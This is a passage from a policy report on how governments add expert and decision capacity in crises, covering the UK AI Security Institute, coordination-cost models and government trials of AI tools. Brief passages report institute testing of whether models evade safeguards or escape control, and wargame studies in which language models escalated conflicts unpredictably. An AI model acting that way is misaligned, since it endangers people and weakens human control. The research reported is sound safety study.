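President Obama asked Jeffrey Zients, a businessman and former budget official, to lead the repair, and a small group of engineers from technology companies joined him. Because of the ban on voluntary work, a contractor hired some of them as hourly workers. They first set up proper monitoring, since the people running the site could not see which parts were failing. Mikey Dickerson, an engineer from Google, ran short meetings twice a day where the people who knew most about a fault spoke, whatever their rank. Zients put one contractor in charge of coordinating the others.

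The administration said that by 1 December, pages that had taken eight seconds to load took less than one. The site was working more than 90% of the time, up from 43% at the start of November.

The contractors' own programmers, who were already on the project, did much of the repair work. The newcomers knew how to find the most important faults, and Zients had the authority to make a contractor fix those first. Without him, Dickerson's group might have identified the faults but left others to argue over what to do about them.

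In August 2014 the White House created the US Digital Service, headed by Dickerson, so that the government would not have to assemble such a group from nothing again. Its technologists served for up to four years, so they could work for the government without giving up an industry career.

### Britain's AI institute

Britain had to start almost from nothing in 2023, when it set up an AI taskforce modelled on Kate Bingham's vaccine taskforce. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher in frontier AI (the most capable models), who had three years' experience. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) says that 11 weeks later its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. American agencies typically needed more than 11 weeks to fill one post.

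By the end of October, the team had tripled in size and its combined experience had reached 150 years, according to Hogarth (2023). The government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, which reported 168 years of experience in January 2024. By then, one of the taskforce's early recruits had left after six months to return to his university.

Years of experience are an odd measure, because one person with 20 years counts as much as ten people with two years each. Headcount has grown more steadily. The AI Security Institute, as it has been called since 2025, had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It has since grown to more than 100, with separate teams for policy and operations, and has £66 million a year to spend. It published its first test results 11 months after Hogarth arrived, but had already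 tested at least one unreleased model by then.

The institute now tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can get round the safeguards. It also studies whether models can escape human control or sway people's opinions. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

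The taskforce's hardest job was persuading leading researchers to join. It admitted that it could compete only on mission, not on pay, Computer Weekly reported. But the government did raise pay a good deal. A 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, *Misuse Red Team*, offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, a technical allowance adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605, nearly doubling a specialist's pay without raising the pay scale for other civil servants. Even so, many recruits had turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies.

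The same advertisement lists up to six selection stages. Successful candidates must also pass a criminal record check and basic security vetting before they can start. The institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, which would widen the pool, since many of the best researchers in the field are not British.

In July 2026 the UK government abolished its science department and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete became the institute's director in August. Being closer to the prime minister may help the institute get answers from other departments. But in September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it needed for an inquiry into AI and jobs was still unconfirmed almost two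 months after it asked. The reorganisation may explain the delay, but the delay could also be an early sign that too many people want one small group's time.

### American hiring, cuts and rehiring

The United States started at about the same time. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a government-wide effort to hire AI specialists, and agencies had taken on more than 200 by the following summer.

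Much of this capacity did not last. In January 2025 President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. The next month officials dismissed about 40 of its technologists, and 21 others resigned in protest. On 1 March the government closed 18F, another in-house technology team. Agencies also dismissed many employees still on probation, who had little legal protection. The specialists from the hiring effort were among the newest staff.

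The government then began hiring again. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, to work in agencies for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Technology companies agreed to lend managers and to consider participants for jobs afterwards. *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (Bracken, 2026) describes similar recruiting at the Treasury.

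The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other vital services from hackers, has taken much longer to rebuild its staff than to cut it. It lost about a third of its staff after the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and by May 2026 it was planning to hire more than 300 people. In September, about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026).

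The Commerce Department's AI centre, the American counterpart of the British institute, has also had a difficult year. Officials recently renamed the centre, previously known as CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of the centre's parent agency has filled in since then. On 30 September, the centre's careers page described six small teams, none of which was hiring.

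The centre has a regular budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the full annual cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if the centre bought no computing power. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but its estimate is close to what Britain already spends on its institute.

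Pay limits do not explain the gap between the two bodies. The top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025, roughly equal to £145,000. The American centre accepts only US citizens, which narrows its choice, but the larger differences are in funding and stability. The short tenures of its last two directors could discourage experts from leaving well-paid jobs to join.

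### What experts need around them

An expert hired during a crisis mainly helps with one step, working out what a problem means. Other people still have to supply the papers and equipment, take the question to someone who can decide it, and make sure the decision is carried out. New experts also take up their colleagues' time while they learn the job.

Support staff are the cheapest part of bringing in outside experts, and they save researchers' time. If eight researchers each spend one day a week arranging contracts, travel and access to computers, they lose eight working days a week between them. One full-time administrator who knows the procedures could probably do most of that work. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, based on organisations such as the British institute. Bletchley needed a far higher proportion of support staff because clerks did by hand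 much of what computers do now.

The need for authority is harder to meet. The British institute has no regulatory power. Companies give it access voluntarily, and if it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company and ministers but cannot order a repair. In an emergency, its knowledge is useful only to the extent that the people it informs have the power to act. The American centre may gain influence from a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information. But critics told the Associated Press that officials there could alter or suppress findings that displeased the technology industry.

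Experts also need a colleague who knows how government works. Hogarth, who wrote that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", got Ollie Ilott as the taskforce's director. Ilott had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Someone with that background knows which official can approve an unusual salary and whose objection to it will matter. His move also meant that the prime minister's office lost someone who was good at this.

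### Industry capture and ignorance

Truman's worry about divided loyalties also applies to AI. A government is captured when it starts serving the industry it is supposed to oversee, which can happen without bribery if its experts share the industry's assumptions or hope to work there again. Advisory panels can have the same problem. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 12 of the first 13 people Trump named to his science advisory council in March 2026 came from business, nearly all of them current or former chief executives. Eight of the 15 members of his first-term council were university scientists.

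Selling shares removes one conflict of interest, but it can be very expensive. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the taskforce. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of perhaps $900 billion. Requiring experts to sell protects the public, but it will also put off some of the best candidates. It doesn't address conflicts that come from friendships or future jobs, though Britain's ordinary rules on what officials may do after they leave government also cover the institute's staff.

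A government without its own experts can be just as dependent on industry. Before the United States entered the Second World War, officials assured the public that the country had enough aluminium, and it then ran short. The Truman Committee blamed the officials partly for trusting Alcoa, which produced nearly all of the country's supply. They would have needed people who understood aluminium production to check Alcoa's figures, and most of those people worked for Alcoa. AI puts governments in a similar position. IFP points out that companies keep secret much of what they know about their best models, and that the briefings policymakers get tend to be "high-level and sanitized".

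For a government with one AI researcher, ignorance is a greater danger than capture by industry, because the government must take the companies' word on almost everything. Capture becomes the greater danger once the government has a capable team and starts to write rules or award contracts worth billions to the team's former employers. The government can limit this risk by letting people from industry run tests and explain the results, while officials with no stake in the companies make the decisions. Those officials must understand enough to disagree with the experts, or the experts will in effect make the decisions.

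Hiring some researchers from universities helps, since they can challenge colleagues who came from the companies. Publishing the tests also helps, because outsiders can then look for mistakes or favouritism. The British institute publishes much of its research but shares some only with companies and selected government agencies, which is reasonable when a report explains how to make a weapon. The American centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

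## Keeping coordination costs from consuming the gains

Each person who joins a crisis organisation adds hours of work, but also has to learn the job and coordinate with colleagues. The time spent coordinating can grow much faster than the number of staff, so doubling the staff usually produces less than twice the output, and sometimes reduces it.

### Counting the links

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225. If every pair needs five minutes a day to keep its work consistent, each person in a group of ten spends 45 minutes a day on this. Each person in a group of 50 spends just over four hours, and in a group of 100 more than eight, which leaves no time in an eight-hour workday for the work itself.

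Few organisations are this interconnected, because most people in a ministry never need to speak to most of the others. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975), who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, applies the count only to work in which people must coordinate each part separately with every other part. He contrasts programming with reaping wheat, which workers can divide up without talking to each other. Crisis work includes both kinds. Each typist at Bletchley Park could take a separate pile of messages, but the officials choosing evacuees from Kabul had to rank applicants against others whose cases only their colleagues had read.

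### Adding people late

Brooks is best known for the law that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which he admitted was "oversimplifying outrageously". In his example, three people have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months. The first quarter takes two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working. Seven person-months of work then remain, and the five people can do only five of them by the deadline.

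The project's lateness does not yet prove Brooks's law. The original three people would have finished after five months on their own, and the team of five finishes after about 4.4 months if only the training is counted. The larger team loses that lead only if redividing the work and testing the extra pieces together takes another three person-months. Brooks thought this extra work would cancel the gain, but he did not measure it. His arithmetic supports the weaker claim that late additions help much less than a manager expects and may not help at all.

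The law also assumes a job that should end soon, whereas a pandemic can last for years. In a crisis, the value of adding people depends on how much of the busiest period is left. Suppose newcomers need two weeks to learn the work, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time while learning. Training each newcomer then uses one week of expert work. Someone who joins with six weeks of the peak left contributes four weeks of work. With three weeks left, the newcomer contributes one week, which only replaces the expert's lost time, and with two weeks left the newcomer contributes nothing before the peak ends. Someone who joins two weeks before the peak can work through all of it, and learns while the experienced colleague has time to teach.

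V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, cited in Brooks's *Notes and References*, estimated that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30% a year. Faster growth, in his view, strains the informal network through which people find out whom to ask. This can't be a general limit, since at 30% a year Bletchley Park would have had roughly 800 people in early 1945 instead of nearly 9,000. But much of Bletchley's growth was in support work, which is easier to divide among more people than software development is.

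### Work that must pass through one person

Some work does not divide at all. If a minister has to approve certain steps personally, those steps take as long with ten teams as with one. Let s be the share of the job that must go through the minister, measured by time when a single team does everything else, and let N be the number of teams that divide the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

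If s is a tenth, ten teams finish about 5.3 times as fast as one. Adding more teams shrinks the second term towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/0.1, or tenfold, but never exceeds it.

The argument comes from computer design, where Gene Amdahl made it in 1967 in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve this share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, which would limit the speedup from parallel machines to five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel work was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

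The same holds for a minister who has ten teams and personally does a tenth of the work. Handing half of that tenth to the teams raises the speed-up from 5.3 to 6.9. Setting up ten more teams would raise it by the same amount but cost far more.

The formula leaves out the time teams spend coordinating with one another. Suppose a job would take one team 100 days, including ten days of decisions by the minister, and each team also loses half a day for each of the other teams it must keep in touch with.

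| Teams | Days by the formula | Days with contact between teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 28 | 30 |
| 10 | 19 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 24 |
| 50 | 11.8 | 36.3 |

Each team beyond the 13th delays the job, and 50 teams take longer than five. The formula leaves out training and the delays that build up when many papers reach the minister at once.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that people who get more processors take on bigger problems. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors ran three enlarged problems more than 1,000 times as fast as a single processor would have. In his version, the sequential part stays the same size while the rest of the job grows. If that part takes a tenth of the total time when ten teams are working, they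 do 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 times as much work as one team could in the same time.

Which version applies to a government depends on how the minister decides. A minister who sets the criteria for an evacuation once does the same work for a thousand applicants as for a hundred, so extra teams can handle almost proportionally more cases. If the minister reviews every tenth applicant in person, that work grows with the number of applicants, and Amdahl's ceiling again limits how much extra teams can help.

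### Pooling information

Even teams that work separately may need someone to combine what they know. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner treated managers as processors of limited capacity and looked for the networks that decide fastest with a given number of managers. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) applies his result to choosing the best of N options when a manager can compare only two at a time.

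Suppose that 16 officials have to find the strongest of 240 proposals, and that each proposal takes an official one unit of time.

1. Every official, including the head, reads 15 proposals and keeps the best. This takes 15 units.
2. Half of the officials each pass their choice to a colleague in the other half, who compares it with their own. This takes one unit and leaves eight proposals.
3. The eight officials who still hold a proposal do the same, and so on until the head has the last one. This takes three more units.

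With P officials, the whole process takes N/P + log₂P units, which here is 15 + 4 = 19. One official working alone would need 240. If 15 officials read the proposals and all report directly to a head who has read none, the process takes 31, because the head must then go through 15 choices one at a time. With twice as many officials and twice as many proposals, Radner's hierarchy needs only one more unit. Economists describe this by saying that the delay in pooling information grows as the logarithm of the organisation's size.

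Schulte and Grüner allow for mistakes and find that the fastest hierarchy also chooses best. If officials prefer the worse of two proposals one time in ten, their model implies that Radner's hierarchy finds the best of the 240 about 31% of the time and the flat one about 22%. The flat one does worse because the best proposal has to survive more comparisons. However, they assume that officials are just as accurate when they are tired or rushed.

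The result depends on officials being able to summarize information at each step without losing anything that matters later. They can do this when adding up free hospital beds or ranking proposals on one agreed scale, but not when deciding whether to evacuate a city. That decision requires considering reports on roads, weather and hospitals together, and an official who sees only the road reports may not know which details to pass on.

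Layers also make the centre's information older. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) models an office that repeatedly shares out a resource among users whose needs keep changing. If the resource were oxygen for 64 hospitals and each step of the calculation took an hour, a single central office would work from figures ten hours old. Eight regional offices, each looking after eight hospitals, could divide their region's oxygen using figures seven hours old, but the centre would have to divide the total among the regions using figures 14 hours old. Van Zandt finds that the regional arrangement typically costs less overall. The organisation that works best is smaller when needs change faster.

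Central decisions can still be worth the delay. Van Zandt and Radner (1999) find in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* that large organisations gain when news about one part helps to predict the others. In an epidemic, for example, officials can use a rise in infections in one city to anticipate a rise in neighbouring cities. They can usually learn much less from a local fire about what will happen elsewhere.

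### Nearly separable parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) offers a way to think about where to divide an organisation. He calls a system "nearly decomposable" when interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach about the same temperature within a few hours, but the whole building takes several days to even out. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run only the average temperature of the other rooms affects it. Simon compares the boundaries between departments to the walls between rooms.

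Dividing people into separate teams sharply cuts the number of links between them. If 50 people form five teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs who communicate falls from 1,225 to 235. Galbraith's self-contained tasks aim to do the same, as did the Controlled Materials Plan, under which the navy needed to know how much steel it had but not what the army was building with the rest.

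But a crisis often creates links between teams that normally work separately, as when ambulances and food lorries need the same diesel. Some parts of a system are also linked to most of the others. Simon noted that this is true of household consumption in an economy, and the finance ministry is similarly connected within a government, because every team needs money. Giving each team a budget at the start removes many of those links.

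Dividing work into separate parts also limits how much is lost to an interruption. Simon describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds his from stable groups of about ten parts, so he loses only the group he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call as each part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. The same principle applies in a ministry, although nobody should expect so large a ratio. If the minister calls away a team that is writing separate orders on transport and housing, any order it has finished can still be used. A team interrupted while drafting a single plan may have nothing usable.

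### Cabinet size in 197 countries

C. Northcote Parkinson, a British historian, suggested half in jest in the 1950s that a cabinet stops working once it has about 20 members. *To how many politicians should government be left?* (Klimek, Hanel and Thurner, 2008) tested this with a CIA list of ministers in 197 countries and territories in 2007. Cabinets had between 5 and 54 members, most often 13 to 20. The paper compared cabinet size with a United Nations index of income, health and education, and with three World Bank ratings of government.

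Countries with larger cabinets tended to have worse results. Cabinet size had a correlation of −0.88 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship) with both the United Nations index and political stability, −0.82 with citizens' say in government and −0.73 with government effectiveness. Average results were below the world average for cabinets with more than about 20 members.

These correlations look stronger than they are, because Klimek and colleagues first averaged the countries with the same cabinet size. That left 34 averages, and Sri Lanka, the only country with 54 ministers, counted as much as the 15 countries with 19 combined. Averaging also hides how much countries with the same cabinet size differ. Denmark, Eritrea and Libya all had 19 ministers, while Canada had 32 and Australia and New Zealand had 27 each.

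The researchers explain the pattern with a simulation. Each member of a cabinet holds a yes or no opinion and listens to at most eight others, mostly close allies. In random order, members adopt a view if more than 60% of those they listen to hold it. The researchers ran the simulation 100,000 times and counted how often the group failed to agree unanimously. Groups of fewer than ten always agreed, except for groups of eight, which could get stuck at four against four. Between 10 and about 20 members, each extra member raised the chance of failing to agree by 1.3 percentage points. Above that, each extra member raised it by about half as much.

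So even in the simulation, a cabinet doesn't suddenly stop working when it adds a 21st minister. Klimek and colleagues argue that the smaller increase is itself the danger, because once another member makes little difference, ministers have less reason to resist adding one, and the cabinet keeps growing. A companion paper, *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008), retells Parkinson's account of British history, which fits this argument. Five times between 1257 and 1955, the country's highest council grew past about 20 members and gave way to a smaller one. But the turning point in the simulation shifts when each member listens to six colleagues instead of eight. The simulated cabinet also has no prime minister who can end an argument.

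The study does not show that large cabinets cause bad government. The cause could run the other way, if leaders of unstable countries give every faction a ministry to keep the peace. Klimek and colleagues suggest that cabinets grow where they have little power, since a seat is then less exclusive. They found that a country's area and population did not explain the pattern, but they did not adjust for wealth or region, even though large cabinets were more common in Africa and Asia. A study that followed the same countries before and after they changed the size of their cabinets would be more convincing.

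Cutting membership is also hard. In 2008 the European Union planned to shrink its executive, the European Commission, from 27 members to 18, a plan Klimek and colleagues welcomed. Its member states later decided to keep one commissioner each. A government that cannot shrink a committee can still specify who makes its final decisions.

### Designing for less coordination

The most useful rule is to give each team a whole task. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, reports that a manager at Microsoft gave each team of 30 to 40 people a set of features to build, test and document. The teams set their own schedules and settled their own disputes. Managers who had tried delegating this way were delighted. Team members liked it too, but thought their managers had given up somewhat less control than the managers believed. In a crisis, a team responsible for hospital oxygen might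 include a buyer, a lawyer and someone who can book lorries.

Teams that have to deal with each other should do so through a few fixed channels. At IBM, Brooks gave every programmer the whole project's documents, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. He dismissed the opposite approach, hiding the inside of each part from everyone else, as a recipe for disaster, but twenty years later he wrote that he had been wrong. A crisis team could likewise publish a page that lists what it supplies, what it needs and whom to contact. The page must define its terms, because hiding details can also hide misunderstandings. If one team counts a hospital bed as free when it is empty and another only when there is also a nurse for it, their plans will clash.

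Disputes between teams need a named person to settle them by a set deadline. Otherwise they go to a meeting, and a one-hour meeting of 16 people uses two working days of staff time. Calling people in only for their own items, as Lloyd George's War Cabinet did, saves some of that time.

When a team falls behind, Brooks recommends that leaders consider a later deadline or a smaller task as well as adding people, which is usually their first idea. He warns that if nobody cuts the task openly, people working in haste will leave parts of it undone without saying so. Moving the work elsewhere is riskier still. Brooks had seen about half a dozen attempts to move a software project between laboratories, and each time the new team in effect started again, even with good documents and some of the original staff.

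Several signs suggest that overhead is using up the gains.

| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff numbers rise but completed actions do not | The new people are not at the bottleneck | Find the step where matters wait, and stop hiring for the others |
| Experienced staff spend most of the day briefing others | Too many people arrived at once | Pause arrivals and make one person the trainer |
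| Several teams ask the same official the same question | Too many channels | Name one contact in each team |
| An item keeps returning to the agenda | Nobody has the authority to settle it | Name a decider and a deadline |
| Teams finish their parts and then wait for each other | A boundary cuts through a single task | Merge the teams or move the boundary |

Each of these can have other causes, so it is worth checking a sample of 20 requests before reorganising. An official can note when each request arrived, when someone acted on it, and how long it waited for another team. If that wait grows as staff arrive, hiring more people will probably lengthen it further.

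## Using AI to add analysis and decision capacity

AI may let a government add capacity without the training and meetings that new staff require, because an AI system can start work within minutes and the government can run as many copies as it has computers for. But somebody usually has to check the system's work before the government acts on it, so the capacity AI adds depends largely on how long the checking takes and who has to do it.

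### The Kabul inbox with AI

If the evacuation from Kabul happened today, AI could help at each step of a decision. Language models, which read and write text, could open the Afghan judge's email as soon as it arrived, summarise the case, and apply the same definition of "activist" or "judge" to every applicant. Forecasting software could estimate how many people would get through the airport gate each day.

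A model could have given the Foreign Secretary several draft ways of ranking applicants and listed who would gain or lose under each. It could have simulated what would happen under each ranking if the flights ended two days early. It could also have checked delivery by keeping a running count of the people soldiers had called, so that the soldiers did not have to stop calling to count them.

All of this would have brought the question of ranking to ministers days earlier, while they still had time to answer it. It would not have settled whether a judge should rank above a former base guard, and it would not have let more people through the gate.

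The gain also depends on what the government lets the system do with its answers.

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | What people do | What limits the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising | Produces a forecast, summary or draft | Make the decision, with or without the advice | Time to read and decide |
| Acting subject to approval | Prepares a complete action and waits | Approve or reject each action | Number of approvals people can give |
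| Acting within set limits | Acts by itself inside the limits and refers everything else | Set the limits, handle exceptions and audit samples | Number of exceptions and audits |

Suppose a minister has five hours a day for decisions and spends half an hour on each, so she can make ten. If AI cuts her staff's preparation from ten hours per decision to two, each paper reaches her sooner, but she still makes only ten decisions a day. If she instead sets limits within which nine in ten matters can be decided without her, a hundred matters can be settled each day, and she decides only the ten exceptions. This gives away far more authority, and it works only if she can describe in advance which matters are safe to delegate.

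### Hurricane forecasts

Some of the best evidence on AI advice in government comes from the US National Hurricane Center, which first used AI models in its daily operations in 2025. Every six hours its forecasters predict where each storm will be up to five days ahead, and after the season they compare the predictions with what happened. They measure skill against a simple statistical model that knows only how the storm is moving and how past storms behaved:

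skill = 100 × (error of the simple model − error of the forecast) / error of the simple model

If the simple model misses by 100 miles and the forecast by 28, the skill is 72%. In 2025, the center's Atlantic forecasts of storms' positions two days ahead reached 72% skill.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's AI model did slightly better than the National Hurricane Center's Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms of the season because the model was not yet available. The model also excelled in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind also had the best forecasts of storm strength at most time ranges, with the center second.

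The lead has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center or any other public model. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry put the model's advantage over the center at up to 30% for positions five days ahead.

The center's forecasters could see the AI's predictions, so these comparisons do not show how well either would have done alone. In October 2025, four days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, the center predicted its position to within 11 nautical miles. Slides by NOAA, the center's parent agency, rate DeepMind's predictions for that storm as comparable to the official ones or slightly better.

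Human forecasters still contribute in ways that average errors don't measure. Cangialosi and colleagues point out that a forecast that changes little between updates is easier to plan around, and that the official forecasts were notably consistent from one update to the next between 2023 and 2025. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the center also predicted sudden strengthening better than the models did.

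Hurricane forecasting suits AI because forecasters learn within five days whether each prediction was right. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, fewer than usual, and could check all of them. Few questions that reach a cabinet have answers that can be checked so soon. Even with an excellent forecast, a governor must still decide whether to order an evacuation that may prove unnecessary.

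### Copilot in the British civil service

Time savings in office work are harder to measure. From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff at 12 British public bodies, including the Foreign Office, tried Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for emails, documents and meetings. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that the 7,115 users who answered a survey estimated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would have been about nine minutes a day. Policy teams, whose work is closest to ministers' decisions, had trouble using the tool on nuanced questions and on sources with conflicting opinions.

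The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, also ran its own evaluation with 1,000 licences and got a less favourable result. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked staff to keep a diary of each use for a week. It counted the time as a loss if they threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to half an hour. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours, but scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot.

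The evaluators also watched a few people do set tasks and scored the results out of five.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

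Only six people with Copilot and five without took part, so one weak performer could change a row of the results. Still, people who kept diaries had reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, which suggests that users may not notice when it slows them down.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Some staff told interviewers they used the time for strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the times and scores are out of date. But saving an official half an hour a day speeds up decisions only if they were waiting for that official.

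### Sorting 50,000 responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its AI team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. The tool proposes a list of themes, policy officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then labels each response with the themes it contains.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the labelling on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed the labels on 87,738 responses. It measured agreement with a score called F1:

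F1 = 2 × number of shared themes / (themes from Consult + themes from the reviewer)

If Consult finds themes A and B, and the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, higher than the 0.710 that two reviewers averaged against each other.

These scores do not show that Consult was better than the reviewers, because the reviewers saw its labels first and could simply accept them. Two edited copies of almost any draft would probably differ more from each other than either does from the draft. The reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses. If two reviewers did this independently, both would leave the same response unchanged 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and their labels would match somewhat more often than that because they would sometimes make the same correction. Pairs of reviewers actually matched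 65% of the time. A fairer test would have reviewers label some responses without seeing Consult's labels.

The time savings are more convincing. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Reviewers in the benefits consultation typically took 19 seconds per response. At that pace, 22 hours would be enough to review about 4,200 responses, or 8% of the total.

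Checking a sample is a good way to measure how often the tool makes mistakes, but it can easily miss a single important response, such as an engineer's warning about a particular dam. The water review's staff reduced this risk by also reading stakeholders' responses in detail themselves.

### Choosing targets in the Iran war

In defence, the pace is faster and outsiders can check much less. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the selection of targets. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, after the United States went to war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

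That is about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. People could still have examined each target before approving a strike. With one officer spending half an hour on each target, 15 officers on 12-hour shifts could cover them all. But Stanley's figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target or how many strikes hit the wrong place. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

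The pressure on approval will probably grow. A newer tool uses AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes continuing concerns about how to govern them. An officer who gets more options within seconds still has no extra time to find out what is inside a building.

Faster targeting also moved the bottleneck to supply. Stanley asked whether the military's supply chains could support that pace for months or years, and admitted that his department was not good at connecting its supply data from the manufacturer to the front.

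### Advice that nobody can check quickly

Models are much worse at some kinds of judgement than at forecasting storms. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it, so general progress in AI had not fixed the problem.

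A larger test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), had similar results. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The models often found the right topics but rarely the specific approaches that researchers chose. When experts rated the ideas without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on their chance of success. Choosing policy differs from choosing research, but both involve backing a plan long before anyone knows whether it works.

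Wargames come closer to a cabinet's work. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

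A minister who used such a simulation to predict an opponent's response could therefore get a plausible answer that ignored who the opponent was. Rivera and colleagues (2024) let five models run simulated countries and found that all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Both experiments used older models, and newer ones may behave quite differently. The experts weren't facing a real war, so matching them would not prove that a model gives good advice.

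### Do officials trust machines too much?

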